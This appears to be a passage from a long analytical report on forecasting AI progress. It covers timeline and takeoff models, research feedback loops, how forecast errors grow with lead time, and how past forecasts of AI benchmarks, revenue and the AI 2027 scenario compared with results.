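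The model also links short timelines to fast takeoff. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% are more aggressive than the old model's median settings, about twice the share among all simulations. If AI needs little additional computing power and research to reach the first milestone, it probably needs little to reach the later ones too. Kokotajlo is unsure about this link, because if the milestone arrives late, companies will have far more chips by then, which could make takeoff faster.

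### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a version with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its two equations are

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (ln(C · S) − ln E))

L is the amount of human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of them, and v sets how quickly f rises after that. The exponents α and ζ describe the returns to labour and to computing power, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses for time horizons.

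The term L ÷ (1 − f) assumes that humans do only the tasks AI cannot do. If AI can do half the tasks, people have twice as much time for the rest, and if it can do 99%, they have 100 times as much. But in Kwa's ranges, α is between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a hundredfold increase in effective labour makes research only 1.6 to 5 times as productive.

Software improvements alone can never cause an explosion in this model. Better software helps research, which adds at most α · v to the exponent of S, but research also gets harder, which subtracts β. Even with the most favourable values in Kwa's ranges (α = 0.35, v = 0.67 and β = 0.3), ε is about −0.07. He made deliberately conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates the last remaining tasks.

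Nevertheless, the median date for 99% automation is 2032, mainly because the model assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. By 2035, software efficiency has improved between 1,000-fold and 10-million-fold in most simulations, and research output has risen 300-fold to 3,000-fold. A forecast of very powerful AI in the early 2030s therefore does not require an intelligence explosion. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will show superhuman AI researchers arriving before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

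That is a strong claim for a model that took about 15 hours to build. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, based on other timeline models and on asking around, so his model's agreement with the AI Futures Model is not independent confirmation. The agreement does suggest that the larger model's arrival dates don't depend on its more elaborate parts. Kwa makes no such claim about takeoff, because his model doesn't represent research taste separately.

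Kwa's most important finding about the larger model is that changing one parameter alone can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter sets how much shorter or longer each successive doubling of the time horizon becomes. Kwa doubts that time horizons are defined well enough to determine its value. He thinks rough estimates of a more direct measure, such as how much AI speeds up research, would narrow the range of dates much more.

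### New anchors in 2026

The AI Futures Project moved in that direction in August 2026. It kept the time-horizon method but added two other ways to determine how capable an Automated Coder must be, and gave the most weight to coding uplift.

The model uses the present uplift and its doubling time to estimate how coding tasks are distributed by difficulty, then calculates the capability at which AI can do all of them. The forecaster no longer has to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. The assumption of faster-than-exponential growth also matters much less, because uplift needs only five doublings to go from 2x to about 30x. The time horizon needs ten or more to go from hours to several working years, which gives small changes in the doubling time longer to accumulate.

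The revenue method still requires guessing how much annual revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than to do research.

The new allowance for training time made very fast takeoffs less likely, but an evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested they were more likely, and Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group also stopped assuming that AI isn't yet speeding up progress, because this was increasingly wrong.

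The new anchors make the forecast arrival date less dependent on one unmeasurable parameter, but they do little to improve the takeoff forecast. Coding uplift provides hardly any information about research taste, which determines how the second and third stages go. Halstead therefore adjusted the simulated takeoffs by hand. He capped many of them at two, five or ten years because the model ignores AI's effect on chip production. He also gave a 25% chance that unforeseen delays would make takeoff last at least six months.

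### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three quantities:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of AI capability to software > 1

Each is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research corresponds to 1 ÷ β in Lifland's notation, and the product of the other two corresponds to M.

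The paper estimates the return to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it sets the return to 1. It estimates how capability responds to software from data on how the Epoch index rises with training compute. By this estimate, the index gains 6.5 points each time software efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

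The condition then requires each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. The paper uses reports of how much AI helps engineers to calculate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the first coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore real but too weak to sustain itself. In the equation at the start, ε would be about −0.4. The paper adds that there is ample evidence that the feedback is getting stronger.

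Neither number is reliable enough to settle the question. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the paper, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. But this conflicts with other data, because a tenfold software gain would by itself raise the index by 15 points a year, the entire increase that Epoch AI observes, even though training compute is also growing rapidly. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

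The estimate of 9% also depends on what AI companies report about themselves. In a METR survey of technical workers, respondents put their productivity gain at 1.4x to 2x, and Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4x. Anthropic found that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and even accurate figures for engineers would not show how much research as a whole has sped up.

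The loop could also weaken as it speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If research can't progress without experiments, a shortage of chips will soon limit what better AI researchers can achieve. A study that tried to measure how far extra labour can replace experiments was inconclusive.

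AI may also improve only some parts of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the computation used in training, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces the total computation by 45%, and making it infinitely efficient reduces it by 50%. Overall efficiency can therefore at most double, and a period of rapid acceleration ends at that limit unless AI learns to improve the other step. The paper calls such a period a growth spurt. Recent results on AI research tests are similarly uneven. Leading models beat humans who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

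Revenue creates another feedback loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the AI further. Growth can then accelerate even if software improvements alone could not sustain the acceleration. But building data centres takes longer than changing code, so this acceleration would probably be slower.

In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper is better evidence about which quantities matter than about whether an acceleration will happen.

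### Why takeoff speed is harder to test than an arrival date

Forecasters can check an arrival forecast before the predicted date. A model that predicts an Automated Coder in 2030 also implies values for time horizon, uplift and revenue in 2027, which forecasters can compare with the actual figures that year. Forecasts of takeoff speed allow few such checks, because the most important part of takeoff begins only when AI does nearly all the research, and no company has reached that stage.

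Past data are of little help in testing these models. Kwa would have liked to test his model on data from before 2026, but he considers this infeasible because the model is about automated research, and AI did hardly any research before 2025. A takeoff model can reproduce the whole history of AI even if its feedback terms made no noticeable difference over that period.

Fast progress doesn't prove strong feedback either, because companies have been adding chips, staff and data while AI has been improving. *AI 2027*'s critics and defenders could watch the same acceleration and attribute it to different causes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics and defines one for AI research. It is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to offset growing difficulty. This number can pass 1 before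 any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1. In the table for the feedback equation, progress is slowing in the case where software improves 4.4-fold in a year, and accelerating towards infinity in the case where it improves 5.8-fold.

The AI Futures Model could predict the arrival of the Automated Coder to the month and still be wrong by years about the takeoff that follows. In the model, coding ability largely determines when the Automated Coder arrives, while research taste largely determines what happens afterwards. Lifland considers how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable to be the most important parameter for a fast takeoff, but he told AXRP that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly studied it. The P-Zero evaluation has since provided some data, but only for tasks with checkable answers.

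If takeoff is fast, the evidence will also arrive too late to be much use. In the December 2025 model, the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year was 26%. A year might include only a few major model releases, and outsiders would learn of them after the company did. Uplift is also getting harder to measure, because fewer people are willing to work without AI as a comparison group.

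Researchers could still measure some of the missing quantities before takeoff. Lifland suggests testing how well AI systems predict the results of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Their easiest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who decide how to divide spending between the two, and they would help show whether a shortage of chips would stop the acceleration.

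## How fast forecast errors grow with lead time

AI records are too short to show how quickly forecast errors grow over five or 20 years, but people have recorded the costs of some other technologies for decades.

### A trend with random yearly shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used such records to work out how far wrong a simple trend forecast is likely to be. Their basic model describes the logarithm of a technology's cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line:

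y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n(t) is a random shock. K, the standard deviation of the shocks, measures their typical size. This model is a random walk with drift. Its shocks are permanent, so if a shortage makes solar panels 15% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 15%.

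To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the yearly changes over the last m years and extends the latest value at that rate. New shocks will push the cost off this line. They are independent, so their variances add up to τK². The estimated trend will also be slightly wrong. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast repeats the same mistake every year, so after τ years the variance from this source is τ²K²/m. Together these give

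error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With seven years of data, the typical error in a forecast two years ahead is √(2 + 4/7), or 1.6, times one year's shock. It is 3.7 times at seven years and 8.8 times at 20. New shocks cause most of the error until the lead time exceeds the length of the data series, after which most of it comes from misjudging the trend. More data would reduce only the error in the trend.

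Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each possible year in the records, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the real costs. Errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

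The researchers matched the real errors by assuming that years of unusually fast progress tend to cluster, as do slow ones. They chose the strength of this effect to fit the errors, which gave a value of 0.63, where zero would mean each year's shock is independent. Direct estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 0.25, so some of the extra error may have another cause.

The next table applies the formula to seven years of data, with and without this correction. The last two columns give approximate ranges that should contain the real cost 80% of the time. They use the corrected errors and the yearly shocks in the paper's data, which are 0.15 for solar modules and 0.24 for transistors on the logarithmic scale. A factor of 2 means a range from half the forecast to twice it.

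| Lead time | Typical error in yearly shocks | Typical error, corrected | 80% range, solar modules | 80% range, transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.1 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.6 | 1.9 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.9 |
| 5 years | 2.9 | 3.8 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 3.7 |
| 7 years | 3.7 | 4.9 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 5.4 |
| 20 years | 8.8 | 11.7 | factor of 12 | factor of 56 |

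Whether a range is too wide to be useful depends on how fast the technology improves. At their past rate of improvement, transistors would become about 22,000 times cheaper in 20 years, so an error by a factor of 56 equals only about eight years of progress. Solar modules would become about seven times cheaper in 20 years, so with a possible error by a factor of 12, they might not become cheaper at all. Longer records reduce the uncertainty a great deal. With 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%.

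Fast-improving technologies also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's fitted relationship implies that a typical yearly shock for a fast technology equals nine or ten months of average progress. If AI behaved the same way, a two-year forecast based on seven years of data would typically be wrong by about a year and a half of progress. This is a rough guide at best, because AI time horizons have grown faster than any technology in their data improved.

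Plotting progress against production instead of time does not avoid these errors. Under Wright's law, a common way to do this, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the errors of the two methods had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Agreement between such methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

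### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes that μ never changes. Several of the technologies did change pace, and the test results include the errors this caused, even though the formula has no term for them. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such changes are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

Their selection of technologies weakens this conclusion. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which technologies would keep improving, so the test probably makes trends look more durable than they are. Few of the records were long enough to test forecasts 20 years ahead.

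A slowly changing trend is hard to notice at short lead times. Suppose the growth rate shifts at random every year by a fifth of a typical yearly shock. Each shift affects all later years, so the extra variance grows roughly with the cube of the lead time. In the simple formula with seven years of data, these shifts raise the typical error from 1.6 to 1.7 shocks at two years, from 3.7 to 4.4 at seven years, and from 8.8 to 13.9 at 20 years.

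A sudden change in the growth rate causes large errors much sooner. If a forecaster extends METR's time horizons at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, but the horizons keep doubling every 89 days, as in the post-2024 trend, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 22 after two years.

### How long a trend of unknown cause lasts

A forecaster who understands what drives a trend can estimate when it will change. For anyone who doesn't, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on S-curves recommends Lindy's law, the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In his example, one geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago and another erupted ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else should expect only the second to erupt within the hour.

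The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this intuition into a formula. Suppose a trend has lasted a years so far and will last T years in total. If the present is a random moment in its life, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + t). Therefore

P(at least t more years) = a ÷ (a + t)

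Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made the trend about seven years old when he wrote. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%, and the chance that it ends sooner is 22%, the figure he gives. The chance that it lasts at least seven more years is 7 ÷ 14, or 50%, so the median remaining duration is seven years.

The trend's mean remaining lifetime is infinite. The mean is the sum of the chances of surviving to each future moment, which comes to 7 × ln(1 + t/7) up to year t. This sum is 19 years over the next century and 35 years over the next millennium, and it grows without limit. Alexander's statement that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years is therefore true only of the median. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), a paper on how long alien technologies might remain detectable,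 explains that the mean of a power-law distribution diverges when its exponent is 2 or less, and the exponent in Gott's formula is 2.

Gott thought of the rule at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a paper by the physicist Carlton Caves that criticizes the rule, repeats Gott's account.

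The same formula follows without assuming that the present is a random moment, if a trend has a constant but unknown hazard rate and every value of that rate seems equally likely at the start. Each year that the trend survives makes high rates less plausible, and the chance of surviving t more years is again a ÷ (a + t). The chance of ending in the next year is one in eight for a seven-year trend and one in 15 for a 14-year trend. According to *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that many mechanisms produce this pattern, and that it can be a useful guide when people know little about lifespans.

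Caves's follow-up paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), accepts the formula but not Gott's argument for it. The argument is valid when a thing's age is unknown. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last, and a random arrival time adds no information. For example, nobody would give a 90-year-old a 50% chance of living another 90 years. Caves concludes that the formula suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

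In his baseball example, the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series for 79 years as of 1996, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If each of 30 clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability was 26%. The White Sox won in 2005, which proves little by itself, but the 26% estimate is based on relevant knowledge that the rule leaves out.

Alexander offers the rule only for "conditions of true ignorance", but AI progress has some identifiable time scales, such as how long data centres take to build. The result also depends on when the trend began. He mentions 2017 as another possible starting year, which lowers the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 18%. Counting from the speed-up in 2024 raises it to 50%. A trend can also end by speeding up, so the 22% is not the chance of a plateau.

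The rule nevertheless helps show what a forecast range should cover. Under it, a seven-year trend has an 88% chance of still holding after one year, 58% after five and 26% after 20. A range based on ordinary shocks therefore covers most of the uncertainty at one year, but by 20 years the trend has probably changed, so the range should depend mainly on how it might have changed. Forecasters cannot simply add this uncertainty to the corrected errors, because some of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's test had already changed pace.

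### Expert judgement over decades

Political questions rarely have a trend to extend, so forecasters rely more on judgement. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997 for the following five, ten and 25 years. Both groups estimated the chances that countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

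The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The baseline in the table uses the overall share of events that happened as the probability for every case. Nobody knew that share in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

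| Question | Events that happened | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

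Specialists in nuclear proliferation still had only half the baseline's error at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers in that time, and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in borders did no better than other forecasters. Errors on border questions grew 2.5 times as fast with lead time, and the forecasters' advantage over the baseline shrank from about a third at five years to roughly a tenth at 25.

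A nuclear weapon takes years of preparation, some of it visible to specialists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006.

Many forecasters raised their probabilities too little as the lead time grew. If the risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years implies 36% over ten and 67% over 25, but people tended to stay close to their first answer. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years.

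Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions from small samples and a relatively calm period of history. Participants spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. The scores also depend on which risks happened to materialise. Proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, compared with 13% for the others. The lower estimate improved their scores because no war happened, but they would have scored worse than the others if one had.

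In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence and found little he could use. Many old forecasts are too vague to check, such as a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Others lack probabilities or a baseline, so nobody can tell whether they were difficult. The forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check the results.

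The study he commissioned for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy covered more than 400 long-range forecasts, but it had serious problems too. It treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the deep-space antennas that would exist in 1985, but the study counted it as 13 years wrong because the antennas already existed in 1972.

Muehlhauser also checked the common claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance within five years, which overstates the decline found in its source, Tetlock's earlier research, published in 2005. In that research, experts' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and about 16 points for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that the experts predicted fell from about 16% to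 13%.

### What sets a predictive limit

A commenter in the forum thread *how feasible is long range forecasting* says the title shouldn't be treated as a yes-or-no question, because the answer depends on what people want to forecast. Farmer and Lafond's model helps explain why.

A baseline forecast of "no change" has no error from estimating a trend, but it misses the trend entirely, so its average squared error is K²τ + μ²τ². The trend forecast does better at any lead time τ if the absolute value of μ is larger than K/√m. For solar modules with seven years of data, μ is 0.10 and K/√m is 0.06. So if the trend never changes, extending it beats "no change" at 20 years as well as at one, and there is no predictive limit, however wide the error becomes.

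A trend forecast reaches a predictive limit if the trend stops. Suppose, leaving shocks aside, that growth ends abruptly after L years. The error of a "no change" forecast then stays at L years of growth, while the trend forecast overshoots by one more year of growth each year. The two errors are equal at a lead time of 2L, which is the predictive limit. If a seven-year trend stops after Gott's median of seven more years, the limit is 14 years. But if growth slows to no less than half its old rate, the trend forecast remains better. The limit also depends on the baseline. The natural baseline for an elaborate takeoff model is a simple trend line, which is much harder to beat than "no change" while the trend lasts.

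AI forecasters can probably predict computing power further ahead than the other quantities they use. Companies order chips and start building data centres well before the computing power becomes available, so forecasters can see part of the future supply, much as specialists could see nuclear programmes. Beyond the projects already under way, forecasts depend on how much investors will spend. Hardware trends have also been fairly durable. The transistor series covers 38 years, and its typical yearly shock equals only about six months of progress.

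Benchmark scores often can't be forecast as far ahead, because a test such as METR's can stop being informative before AI stops improving. Developers can write harder tests, but each new test begins with little data, and linking old scores to new ones adds error. Forecasters who predict benchmark scores from computing power also need the relationship between the two to stay the same.

Social effects, such as job losses or new laws, depend on decisions that people have not yet made, some of them in response to the forecasts. Specialist knowledge gave no advantage on the border questions, which are the closest comparison. Social variables that change slowly can still be easy to predict. Someone who gave every country a 0% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within five years would have had a Brier score of 0.02, as good as the specialists'. A forecast can therefore be very accurate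 and still be past its predictive limit, if "no change" would have been just as accurate.

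## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Few AI forecasts from before 2020 combine a probability with a clear test, so most of the forecasts that have been scored looked only one to four years ahead. AI forecasters have made two kinds of error. Their central estimates have been too low or too high, and their ranges have been too narrow, so that outcomes fell outside them more often than the forecasters expected.

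### MATH and MMLU, 2021–2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. The two most notable were MATH, a set of competition math problems his research group had created, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Professional forecasters took part through the website Hypermind.

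Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared forecasts of AI performance for June 2022 with the results. The best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57%, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt found that both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. AI also improved somewhat faster than forecast at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower at classifying images altered to fool it.

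The MATH result came from a single model, Minerva, whose developers published it on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high rather than too low. Whatever the timing, the forecasters had left almost no probability for a jump of this size, although such jumps had happened before. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on another benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7% to 49% within a year.

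Part of the error came from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that without this limit the MMLU result might have fallen inside his 90% range, but he was fairly sure that the MATH result would still have fallen outside his range. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, worked without the limit, but the score that AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

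In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023 results. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution.

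Steinhardt's forecast was better than the reasoning behind it. He had forgotten that larger models also train on more data, which would have made his forecast too low, and that a new record-holder might lack some of the old one's advantages, which would have made it too high.

At least three of the six Hypermind forecasts that Steinhardt evaluated over two years missed badly. If the six forecasts had been independent and their 90% ranges correct, the chance of three or more misses would have been less than 2%. But the same advances in language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the forecasts weren't independent, and the misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they would otherwise be.

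### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about where AI would be at the end of the year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results. The starting scores in the table include OpenAI's o3 model, which some forecasters did not take into account.

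| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The biggest miss was on Cybench. Of the few dozen people who explained their forecasts, some reasoned from how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending its trend, and others expected companies not to publish high scores for hacking.

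The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

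Forecasters overestimated some of AI's effects on the world but badly underestimated its revenue, so their errors were not simply underestimates of benchmarks and overestimates of real-world effects. Their errors on these effects were larger in both directions than on benchmarks, perhaps because they had less data on the effects.

Other groups were much too cautious about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a three-year panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts on many subjects). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey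 closed.

Todd (2026) reviews more of the panel's forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He gives an even higher score of 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, perhaps because the site keeps changing its problems. The next table shows other results from his article. Most of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and actual results passed several of them months before then.

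| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

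Three of Todd's own forecasts fell within his ranges and two were much too slow. He blames the misses on two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also assumed that each percentage point gained on a benchmark takes the same amount of progress. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as rising from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark with very low scores can seem beyond AI's abilities until shortly before AI does well on it.

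He counts the leaders of AI companies among the few who were too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This shows little skill, because a forecaster who assumed no change would have been right too.

The surprises in mathematics were even larger. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

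Individual forecasters had similar trouble in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra rechecks, five months before they were due, ten qualitative predictions she made in January. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of newly proved theorems, she decided this was clearly wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

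### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results AI achieved.

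| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' average across the four was under 10%, partly because they started without knowing Minerva's result on MATH. According to Steinhardt, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55% in the first stage of the tournament, when Minerva had just reached 50.3% or was about to. They raised their forecasts after learning of the result, and so did better than they otherwise would have. The experts knew about Minerva in time, but their range was even narrower than the superforecasters', and Steinhardt thought they had underestimated how wide a 95% range needs to be.

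The superforecasters were cautious about AI but not pessimistic about technology in general. They predicted that renewable hydrogen would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

Across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat a computer program that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the program that extended the trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits simple programs. Judged against these programs, most individual forecasters were already past their predictive limit at two to three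 years.

Forecasters who did well on these questions and those who did badly gave similar estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Accuracy therefore didn't show whose long-range views to trust, though the tournament's organisers had hoped it would. A better test will come in 2030, when more questions close. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

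### AI 2027 against events

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to check than most long-range forecasts because it contains dated numbers. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

That figure depends on how the graders averaged. Of the 15 predictions with numbers, seven were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because they care more about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself.

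The individual results varied widely:

- SWE-bench Verified scores were supposed to reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion, but its value reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central path from the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error.
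- The speed-up of AI research from AI was far behind. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, puts it at 17% of the predicted value.

The last miss was partly due to a wrong starting estimate. After publication, Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the scenario's start.

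Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centres, which are weak evidence of how useful AI is. One of the graders replied that revenue, which reflects real-world value, had since overtaken the scenario. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year by September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in *AI 2027*.

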